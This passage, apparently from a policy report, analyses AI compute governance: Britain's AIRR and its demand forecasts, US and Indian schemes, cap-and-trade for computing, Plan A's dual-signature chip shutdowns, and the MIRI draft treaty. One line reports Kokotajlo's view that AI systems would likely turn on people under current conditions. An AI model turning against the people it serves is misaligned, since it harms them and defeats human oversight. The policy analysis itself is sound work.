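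About two-fifths of the users in that evaluation said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people who get free computing have little reason to say it didn't help, and some would have found computing elsewhere. A companion report estimates that Britain's public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1. AIRR has been open for less than 18 months, so most of that return must still be to come.

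The government could get a much better answer from the lottery, because winners and losers within a tier have proposals of similar quality. It could follow both groups for a few years and compare what they publish, build and sell. The losers' results would show how much the winners would have done without AIRR.

### The forecasts of British demand

The government based its twentyfold goal on a forecast of what public services will need. DSIT commissioned the consultancy McKinsey, which also advises companies on adopting AI, to model supply and demand for computing up to 2035. The model measures this in gigawatts of power for the machines themselves. Britain used 1.8 gigawatts in 2024, including ordinary computing for databases and websites.

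| Forecast demand (gigawatts) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing, 2030 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| All computing, 2035 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| AI only, 2035 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Public-sector AI, 2035 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For businesses, McKinsey predicted how quickly each industry would adopt generative AI and how much each would spend, then converted the spending into power using an operating cost per watt. For consumers, it multiplied how many times a day people would use a language model by the computing needed per use. It estimated training from the known costs of companies such as OpenAI. For most of the years after 2030, it extended the results in line with global trends.

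Inference drives most of the growth, with its share of British demand rising from 16% in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035. The range therefore depends mainly on how many people and firms take up AI, and how much computing each use requires. DSIT called the work preliminary and not an agreed government forecast. DSIT also noted that more efficient models could raise or lower demand, a question raised in the debate over DeepSeek.

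The most quoted result is a shortage of up to 5 gigawatts in 2030, which assumes the highest forecast of demand and a supply of 3.3 gigawatts. With medium demand, the shortage is 3 gigawatts. But DSIT's chart of the medium supply scenario shows 5.3 gigawatts in 2030, which would reduce the shortage at medium demand to only 1 gigawatt. The government's choice of supply figure therefore changes the estimated shortage as much as the difference between high and medium demand does.

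At least one figure in DSIT's document must be wrong. The document puts the cost of training GPT-4 in London at about £9.5 billion, which is more than OpenAI spent on all its computing in 2024. The calculation assumes a one-gigawatt data centre, although the document says training GPT-4 took 10 to 100 megawatts.

A newer forecast by the consultancy Technopolis has similar problems. Salmon reports its estimate that Britain now needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. The present figure implies about 4 million H100s running continuously, which would take roughly three times the power of all Britain's data centres in 2024. Some of this work could run abroad, but Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of the demand. That would be at least 5 billion chip-hours a year, while AIRR's original machines could supply only 57 million. Technopolis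 relied partly on a survey that probably over-represented users of national computers, so the 15% may be too high for the country as a whole.

The goal is also a poor match for AIRR's current work. McKinsey expects public-sector demand to come mainly from inference in healthcare. A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs computing every day for years, while AIRR awards time for projects of up to 12 months. In the high forecast, public services alone would need nearly all of the enlarged AIRR, leaving little for the researchers who use it now.

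### The American and Indian schemes

The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. The pilot pools time on existing government supercomputers with contributions from companies, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft. It initially focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so it gave safety a clearer priority than Britain's open call did. Relying on donations makes a scheme cheap to start, but the donors can leave, and students learn to use the donors' products. In 2023, an official task force proposed a full version costing $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. That annual amount is less than 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

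India subsidizes computing that private companies supply. By late 2025 its government had arranged access to about 38,000 chips of various kinds, nearly six times as many as AIRR had at its launch. Users paid an average of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 cents) an hour, after a subsidy of up to 40%. If an hour costs $2, a 40% subsidy costs the government 80 cents, so the same budget supports two and a half times as many hours as free access would. Users also have a reason not to waste computing time, since they pay for part of it. But researchers with no money get nothing, and free access makes the most difference to them.

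### What public compute can steer

Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could use compute to advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, for example by subsidising research into defences against the misuse of AI. Such research often has no paying customer, so a few million chip-hours could make a large difference. A safety team can test a method on a mid-sized open model with far fewer chips than OpenAI has.

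A government can also attach conditions to the computing power it provides. In June 2026 the European Commission awarded the EUROPA consortium up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year. According to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*, EUROPA had to promise an open model covering all 24 official EU languages and to comply with the AI Act. A commercial developer might not have covered the smaller languages.

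Conditions on public computing affect only those who need it, though. OpenAI has no reason to change its plans to win an award of computing that its own chips could do in 48 minutes. Public computing takes chips away from such companies only when chips are scarce, and then very few, because it adds so little to demand. If AIRR reached 420 exaflops, it would have about 0.5% as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

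That addition is a drawback if the aim is to slow AI, but it is too small to be a strong objection to AIRR. Who receives the public money may matter more. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that some forms of public compute risk simply subsidising incumbent companies, and advises governments to protect their plans from industry lobbying. AIRR's official partners include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE, which all sell computing hardware.

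### Sovereign compute

Governments also want computing power on their own territory. DSIT defines sovereign compute as infrastructure and data located in Britain that the government owns or directly controls, including capacity it rents. It argues that medical records, defence work and other sensitive data should not depend on foreign data centres, and that services such as driverless cars need computers nearby to respond quickly. Neither reason applies to most AI training, which DSIT says can usually take place overseas.

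This kind of sovereignty is limited, because although Isambard-AI stands in Bristol, Nvidia designed its chips and TSMC made them in Taiwan. A foreign government could not switch the machine off by closing a data centre, but it could stop Britain from buying the next machine. DSIT's 2026 hardware plan tries to reduce this dependence by using the government's own demand to create a supplier. Under the plan, the government promises, before the chips are ready, to spend £150 million on new kinds of chip from start-ups and British designers.

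Most of Britain's planned AI computing capacity would be private. The country wants 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, almost as much as McKinsey's medium forecast for computing of every kind that year. By Epoch AI's figures, that could power 4 to 7 million H100-equivalents, at least 40 times the goal for AIRR. In October 2026 the government offered "strategic" data centres help with faster grid connections if they met tests on energy costs, local benefits, the environment, jobs and security, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). One of the tests includes secure computing for the health service, so the government may get more public computing this way than it could afford to buy. A House of Lords committee has since begun to examine whether the plans are realistic, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026).

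Other governments are doing the same. France has announced €109 billion of investment, and the EU has offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven "gigafactories". An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The EU hopes the sites will also be a large, predictable customer for European chip designers.

These ambitions can raise demand even where nobody is short of computing. A company will normally rent foreign chips if they are cheaper, but a government that wants independence will pay for its own. Running them in Britain is expensive, since DSIT put the country's electricity costs in 2023 at about four times those of the United States. Countries could save money by sharing machines. One country's researchers can use a shared machine while another's have less to run, so the group needs fewer chips than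 if each member bought enough for its own busiest week. RAND's *AI ecosystems in the Netherlands and the UK* (2026) contrasts Britain's emphasis on domestic control with the Dutch preference for shared European machines.

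## Plan A and tradable permits for computing

Tradable permits would fix the total amount of computing power and let companies trade the right to use it, whereas public computers add to the supply and let a government choose who uses it. Governments have long used tradable permits to limit air pollution, and two proposals from 2026 would extend them to AI. The first covers the electricity that AI companies use for inference. The second, Plan A, would have the United States and China jointly limit the growth of AI computing and, if necessary, the production of phones and home computers.

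### How cap-and-trade works

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, each use 100 million chip-hours a year, and a government wants to cut the total from 200 million to 140 million. It gives each company permits for 70 million chip-hours and lets them trade the permits.

Each company gives up its least valuable work first, so every further cut costs more than the last. Alpha's cost of cutting one more hour, measured in lost profit, starts at zero and rises by 5 cents with every million hours it cuts. Beta's rises by 10 cents because its work is more valuable. If both cut 30 million hours, the last hour costs Alpha $1.50 and Beta $3. Alpha loses $22.5 million in total and Beta loses $45 million.

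Both gain if Alpha sells Beta a permit for $2. They keep trading until the last hour is worth the same to both, which happens when Alpha has sold 10 million permits. Alpha has then cut 40 million hours at a cost of $40 million, and Beta has cut 20 million at a cost of $20 million. Total use is still 140 million hours, but the combined cost has fallen from $67.5 million to $60 million. The government did not need to know which company's work was more valuable.

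If the government auctioned the permits, the companies would make the same cuts but pay $280 million for the permits. Auctions raise money for the public, but companies accept a scheme more easily when the permits are free.

### A cap or a tax

A tax of $2 per chip-hour would also reduce use to 140 million hours, because each company would give up the hours it values at less than $2. But the government has to set the tax before it knows how much computing the companies will want. This table shows what happens if each company's demand is 30 million hours lower or higher than expected.

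| Hours wanted without a limit | Use under the cap | Permit price | Use under a $2 tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 140 million | $0 | 80 million |
| 200 million | 140 million | $2 | 140 million |
| 260 million | 140 million | $4 | 200 million |

Unexpected demand raises the price of permits under a cap and the amount of computing under a tax. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the better choice depends on whether the harm or the cost of cutting back rises more steeply. A cap is safer if slightly too much computing could be disastrous, but if the harm grows gradually, a tax spares companies very expensive cuts during a boom. A government can also combine the two by selling extra permits once the price reaches a ceiling, but it then gives up control of the total amount of computing.

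Taxes also have to be large to make much difference to AI. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data-centre electricity. An H100 and its share of the site's other equipment draw about 1.45 kilowatts, so the tax would add 7.5 cents to the hourly rental price of about $2. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.11, as Demirer and colleagues estimated for sellers of the same open model, use would fall by about 4%, which is how much the world's computing capacity has been growing every two weeks.

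### What a regulator has to measure

A cap needs a common unit, reliable records and penalties higher than the price of a permit. It also has to cover nearly every large user, because computing that companies hide or move elsewhere isn't counted toward it.

Chips are the easiest unit to count, but a cap on chips lets companies replace old ones with faster ones. A cap on electricity lets the number of operations grow as chips become more efficient. A cap on operations avoids both problems, but regulators must first agree on how to count them. Bornstein and Bedi assume that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 133.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia lists a figure more than seven times as high, 989 trillion, for the circuits that do most AI work.

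Regulators could not rely on the number of prompts customers send, either. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI answered 2.5 billion prompts a day, using about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 35 megawatts, less than 2% of the capacity of the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Research accounts for much of the rest, but roughly half of OpenAI's cloud bill went to inference, so the estimate probably leaves out most of the computing used for reasoning, agents and business customers.

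Chips could keep the records themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would report how much computing an owner had used without revealing the model or its data. A training run uses many chips, so their counts have to be combined. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a design for counting operations across a group of chips, using a secure processor attached to each one. If the cap were on electricity, an ordinary meter could record the usage.

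### Permits for inference

Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce emissions and help universities and small companies compete. They propose a cap on the power that companies use to run models for customers, measured in units such as one megawatt. Only companies that perform more than a certain number of operations would have to take part. They could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and would pay a heavy penalty for exceeding their allowances.

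Training is exempt because Bornstein and Bedi fear that limiting it would harm research. The scheme would therefore do little for a government worried about more capable models. It might even speed up their development, since a company short of inference allowances could move its chips to research.

Companies would get their allowances free, so that they had less reason to move abroad. One way to hand out free allowances is grandfathering, which gives each company a fraction of its past use. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking:

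- allowance = operations × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the power a company may use per operation. Existing pollution schemes base their benchmarks on the average company or on the most efficient 10% of companies. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before.

Suppose a company performs 100 operations and uses one unit of power for each. With a benchmark of 0.9 units per operation, it gets allowances for 90 units of power. It can use 10% less power per operation, buy ten more allowances or serve fewer customers. A company that performs the same 100 operations with only 0.8 units of power each would have ten allowances to sell.

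This formula does not fix the total. If the company doubles its operations, its allowance also doubles, perhaps after a delay if the regulator averages over several years. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and say this will reduce total operations. But if the benchmark and the company's power per operation both halve, the company can perform as many operations as before with half the electricity. The scheme is therefore closer to a tradable efficiency standard than to a cap. As with other efficiency gains, lower costs could attract enough new use to cancel some or all of the saving.

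### What their model shows

In the model, a company chooses how many operations, x, to perform. More operations reduce its model's error, which is 1/x^k, but each costs an amount a. Under cap-and-trade, performing an operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b. The company's best choices are:

- without the scheme: x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))
- with the scheme: x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

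If k is 1 and a is 0.01, the company performs 10 operations without the scheme. With an allowance price of 0.03, it performs 5. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies provably use fewer operations under cap-and-trade, which holds whenever the price is above zero. The formula for x includes the allowance price but not the allowance itself, so a tax of 0.03 would have the same effect on use.

They also find that a company can be better off under the scheme. In this example, its error and costs add up to 0.20 at first. If it gets allowances for 10 operations, uses 5 and sells the other 5, the total after sales falls to 0.10.

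Not all companies can gain this way at once. If every company were like this one and had 10 allowances, each would want to sell 5 and nobody would buy, so the price would fall to zero. The price would be 0.03 only if each company had 5 allowances. The total would then rise to 0.25, leaving every company worse off. Trading moves money between companies, but as a group they lose by using less than they would have chosen. The public could still gain from lower emissions, but the model leaves out that benefit.

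The model also describes inference poorly. Its error term comes from research on how AI models improve with more training, while companies run inference mainly to serve paying customers. A version that included revenue per answer would be more useful for estimating how a price on inference affects demand.

### What Plan A would require

*AI 2040*, which its authors call Plan A, is a recommendation by the AI Futures Project, written as a story about the years to 2040. When it was released in July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

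*Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains how a deal could work between two countries that don't trust each other. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then locate existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander contributed some of the plan's text and co-wrote the group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, so he is well informed but not impartial.

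Chip factories and the companies that buy their chips would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres would have to register, protect themselves against cyberattacks, publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove which code they were running.

Within these limits, companies could keep training and selling AI. The two governments would set a ceiling on model capability and raise it together until the mid-2030s. They would then pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Other countries would get data centres and access to the models in return for following the rules.

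### Chips that two governments can halt

Eventually, either government would be able to stop any chip in the scheme. One way would be to build chips that run only with regularly renewed digital permission from both countries. Each government would sign a message allowing a group of chips to run for, say, another week. The chips would check both signatures and stop if either was missing when the week ended. Neither country would need to send inspectors or soldiers to the site.

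In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, his reply to critics of the plan, Alexander concedes that the technology might not be ready in time. Until it is, data centres would have cruder switches or another feature that made them easy to stop. He expects the equipment for monitoring data centres to take one or two years to develop, and has recommended grants to organisations working on it.

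With a shared switch, a government would gain much less by breaking its promise, but either government could also disrupt the other's economy. If hospitals and power companies depended on AI, threatening to stop their chips could give a government strong leverage in an unrelated dispute. Stolen signing keys or a false alarm could do similar damage. Designers could reduce these dangers by exempting essential services or making chips slow down before they stop, but exemptions would also weaken the control.

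The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) distinguishes controlling where chips go from changing how they work. Plan A does both, so inspectors could still count chips if the switches weren't ready in time. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments can make a later agreement more likely by starting research now that would reduce the cost and security risks of verification.

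### How fast compute could grow

Accounts of the cap differ. Plan A itself limits the growth of robot and computing production to "'only' 4x" a year. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo gives the limit as doubling each year. Tom Davidson says in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that total compute would grow about 100-fold from around 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

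Judging by Davidson's totals, the fourfold limit seems to apply to the early 2030s and the doubling to the years after. To grow 100-fold, compute must multiply by about 4.6 a year over three years, or by about 1.9 a year over seven. Quadrupling every year for three years and then doubling every year for seven would multiply compute by 64 and then by 128, which is close to his estimates.

Neither limit is strict compared with current growth. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, and Epoch AI measured growth of 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. A fourfold limit would restrict companies only if AI and robots had made factories much more productive, as the plan predicts.

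The plan caps the United States at 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Epoch AI counted roughly 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025. If the United States had 72% of those and its stock grew 2.6-fold a year, it would pass 5 billion early in 2032 without any treaty.

Electricity might run out first. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, 5 billion H100-equivalents would need about 4,200 gigawatts, 46 times the record peak demand on the Texas grid. Even chips eight times as efficient would need about 520 gigawatts.

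Plan A puts the price of a robot permit at around $200,000 in 2032, when the United States could have 80 million robots. The proceeds would help pay for a citizens' dividend, which would matter a great deal if, as Rodriguez and Cox report, only 8% of Americans still had jobs by 2036 or 2037. Funding the dividend this way would require companies to pay for their permits, whereas Bornstein and Bedi propose free allowances.

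### Phones, laptops and games consoles

Plan A leaves consumer hardware alone at first. Alexander points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper phone or computer cannot contain one. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would require linking 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world today. If about 7 billion are in use, that is 350 million to 700 million devices. Alexander thinks a government might just be able to organise such a project, but not in secret.

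Linking phones together would be extremely difficult. Alexander says the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used AI chips. Phones have far less memory and exchange data slowly, and people constantly switch them off.

Plan A addresses the risk that an economic boom could greatly increase the number of consumer devices. If production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level, governments might have to limit it with tradable permits, redesign the chips so that nobody could use them to train AI, or do both. If they did both, permits would apply only to ordinary chips, and factories could make unlimited redesigned ones. Alexander also describes a tax that would bring production down to a safe level. Under any of these options, customers would pay more but would not need a licence.

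Without a boom, Alexander expects consumer hardware to reach twice its current level in the mid-2030s. That implies growth of about 8% a year.

### Testing the estimate

The share of devices needed to train a dangerous model depends on how much computing the training takes, which better algorithms reduce every year. The table starts from the plan's 5–10% and shows the share needed later for a model of the same ability, if the number and speed of devices stay the same. The threefold rate is Epoch AI's estimate of recent progress in pre-training, and the 1.3-fold rate is an assumed slower rate under a treaty.

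| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.7–3.3% | 0.19–0.37% | 0.02–0.04% |
| Twofold | 2.5–5% | 0.6–1.3% | 0.16–0.31% |
| 1.3-fold | 3.8–7.7% | 2.3–4.6% | 1.3–2.7% |

At the threefold rate, about 1.4 million to 2.9 million devices would be enough after five years. Doubling the number of devices halves the share needed, but at that rate better algorithms also halve it in less than eight months. Limiting production would therefore gain very little time unless something also slowed progress in algorithms. At the 1.3-fold rate, better algorithms would take more than two and a half years to match a doubling of devices, so limiting production would make more sense.

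The plan tries to slow that progress by requiring companies to publish their research, which would reduce the reward for discovering a better method first. But publication would also spread every new method to anyone with enough hardware. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that training will keep getting cheaper, and gives this as a reason to finish the work within a few decades. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, neither government can verify that the other isn't training one.

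A sudden breakthrough that greatly reduced the compute needed for advanced AI would be worse. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replied to this worry that radically better designs have rarely worked with far less compute than frontier models use. That suggests such a breakthrough is unlikely in any given year, but the plan has to last at least ten years, so the chance of one occurring during that time is higher.

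The trigger also depends on what governments count. Counting devices would treat a cheap phone like a gaming computer, which can do far more AI work. It would also miss improvements in newer devices. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 27% more total processing performance (TPP) than the RTX 4090 had 27 months earlier, or about 11% more a year. At that rate, the total TPP of the top gaming cards Nvidia sells each year would double in under seven years, even if the number sold stayed the same. Permits for an amount of TPP would handle both problems better than permits for individual devices.

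### Permits, taxes or redesigned chips

The cost to consumers depends on how much demand exceeds the cap. Suppose governments hold production at twice today's level and the price elasticity of demand is 1. If people wanted 2.5 times today's production at the old price, permits would raise that price by 25%, so a $1,000 phone would cost $1,250. If a boom raised demand at the old price to ten times today's production, the phone would cost $5,000. Alexander's assurance that you would "just pay the tax" is less comforting in such a boom, which is when the limit is meant to matter, though people's incomes would also have risen.

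A redesigned chip would avoid this cost if it worked, but AI training is even harder to single out than Ethereum mining, which Nvidia's limiter failed to stop. New phones and computers use AI to edit photos or understand speech, so the chip would have to run those models without being able to train others.

Restricting fast connections between chips would help prevent training on a warehouse full of gaming cards, but the 5–10% estimate is for devices scattered around the world and linked by ordinary internet connections, which every phone needs. To prevent training on those devices, designers would have to restrict the calculations they can do or the memory available for them.

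New designs would also leave existing devices unchanged. If people replace a fifth of their devices each year, at least half of devices will still have the old chips after two and a half years. Governments would therefore have to start well before consumer hardware became dangerous. Permits could take effect sooner because they would immediately limit sales of new unrestricted chips, which is the best argument for using both measures.

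### The MIRI draft treaty

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty with much tighter limits. The treaty would also start with the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored site.

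MIRI's ban starts at 1% of California's threshold, and DeepSeek V3's final training run was more than three times that limit. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run at the limit costs about $1.4 million, which many universities and small companies could afford. The ban would therefore stop far more projects than rules aimed at frontier developers would.

The cluster limit helps enforce the training limit, because an owner whose cluster is just below the limit would have to train for years to break the ban. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, though only 18 days to perform 10^22.

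A home computer is far below the cluster limit, since it takes 38 RTX 5090s to equal the TPP of 16 H100s. If inspectors counted gaming cards as AI chips, someone with one or two could carry on as before, but a company with a room full of them could be over the limit. The size of the cluster would then matter more than whether its cards were sold for gaming or AI. Plan A instead regulates AI chips from the start and adds consumer chips only if their numbers grow.

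| | Plan A | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | Permitted below a rising ceiling, then a pause in the mid-2030s | Banned above 10^24 operations |
| AI hardware | Nearly all AI chips in inspected sites | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in monitored sites |
| AI research | Companies must publish it | Bans research that brings superintelligence closer |
| Consumer hardware | Exempt until production approaches twice today's level | Small numbers fall below the cluster limit |

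MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to stop better algorithms from weakening a fixed training limit every year. Enforcing it would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because inspectors cannot observe what researchers are thinking about. In the draft, MIRI accepts costs to industry and financial markets in order to avoid a race to superintelligence.

### Liberty

Several critics called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. Alexander replies that governments already regulate addictive medicines in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database, yet few people would call this tyranny. He guesses that Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent and move the chip industry from about average regulation into the most heavily regulated 5% of industries. An expert he consulted and an AI model gave similar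 estimates for the level of regulation, but these are also guesses.

The comparison with medicines works well for factories and data centres, where a few large companies would do the paperwork. It is less reassuring for consumers, because the rules on medicines, as Alexander admits, cause missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. A cap on phones and laptops would likewise affect people who have nothing to do with AI.

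Alexander also argues that the Trump administration has already adopted several comparable chip controls without any outcry, including identity checks on customers and independent tests of chips. Those conditions come from the January 2026 rule on selling chips such as the H200 to China. They apply to certain exports, whereas Plan A would cover American companies buying chips for use at home. Officials can evidently write such rules, but Americans might still object to controls on domestic purchases.

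Alexander concedes that the plan would bring one real loss of freedom, because after 2030 companies could no longer train new models whose weights anyone could download. He thinks such models may be too expensive to give away by then. The plan would also make companies publish their research so that others could build comparable models. The authors predict that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading developer's compute. Alexander is less confident. A government might adopt the ban but drop the rule on publishing research, which would leave power more concentrated than before.

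### Bargaining and the danger of a breakdown

China has some reason to agree, because an enforced tie would be better than losing the race. But if both countries' hardware grew at the same rate, the United States would keep its roughly sevenfold lead, and a US cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents would mean a cap of only about 700 million for China. Caps based on population would give China about four times as much as the United States. Equal caps would fall between these, but the United States would have to give up its lead. Negotiators would also have to define "robot", which could mean anything from a factory arm to a self-driving car.

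Domestic politics could be as difficult. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government convinced of the danger would take over the AI companies. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under current conditions. Alexander responds to doubts about feasibility by saying that governments would adopt the plan only in a crisis, and would need a worked-out proposal by then. In the story, that happens in 2028 or 2029.

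Forethought's article raises a more serious problem with the cap itself, which is that Plan A slows progress in algorithms from about 2030 but lets the world accumulate around 10,000 times as much compute by 2040. If the agreement collapsed, developers could use all that hardware to improve AI much faster than they could have in 2030.

The plan relies partly on deterrence to prevent such a collapse. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists "mutually assured compute destruction" among the ideas readers are most likely to remember. Each country would be able to destroy the other's computers if the deal failed, so neither could expect to break the deal and keep its hardware. That might work, but both governments would have to believe the threat during a crisis, when each would be tempted to strike first.

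A tighter cap would leave less hardware to misuse, but also less for AI safety research, and it would slow the economic growth that is supposed to keep both countries in the agreement. The fourfold limit makes sense only if that research succeeds before the agreement breaks down. If the agreement is likely to fail early, compute should grow much more slowly.
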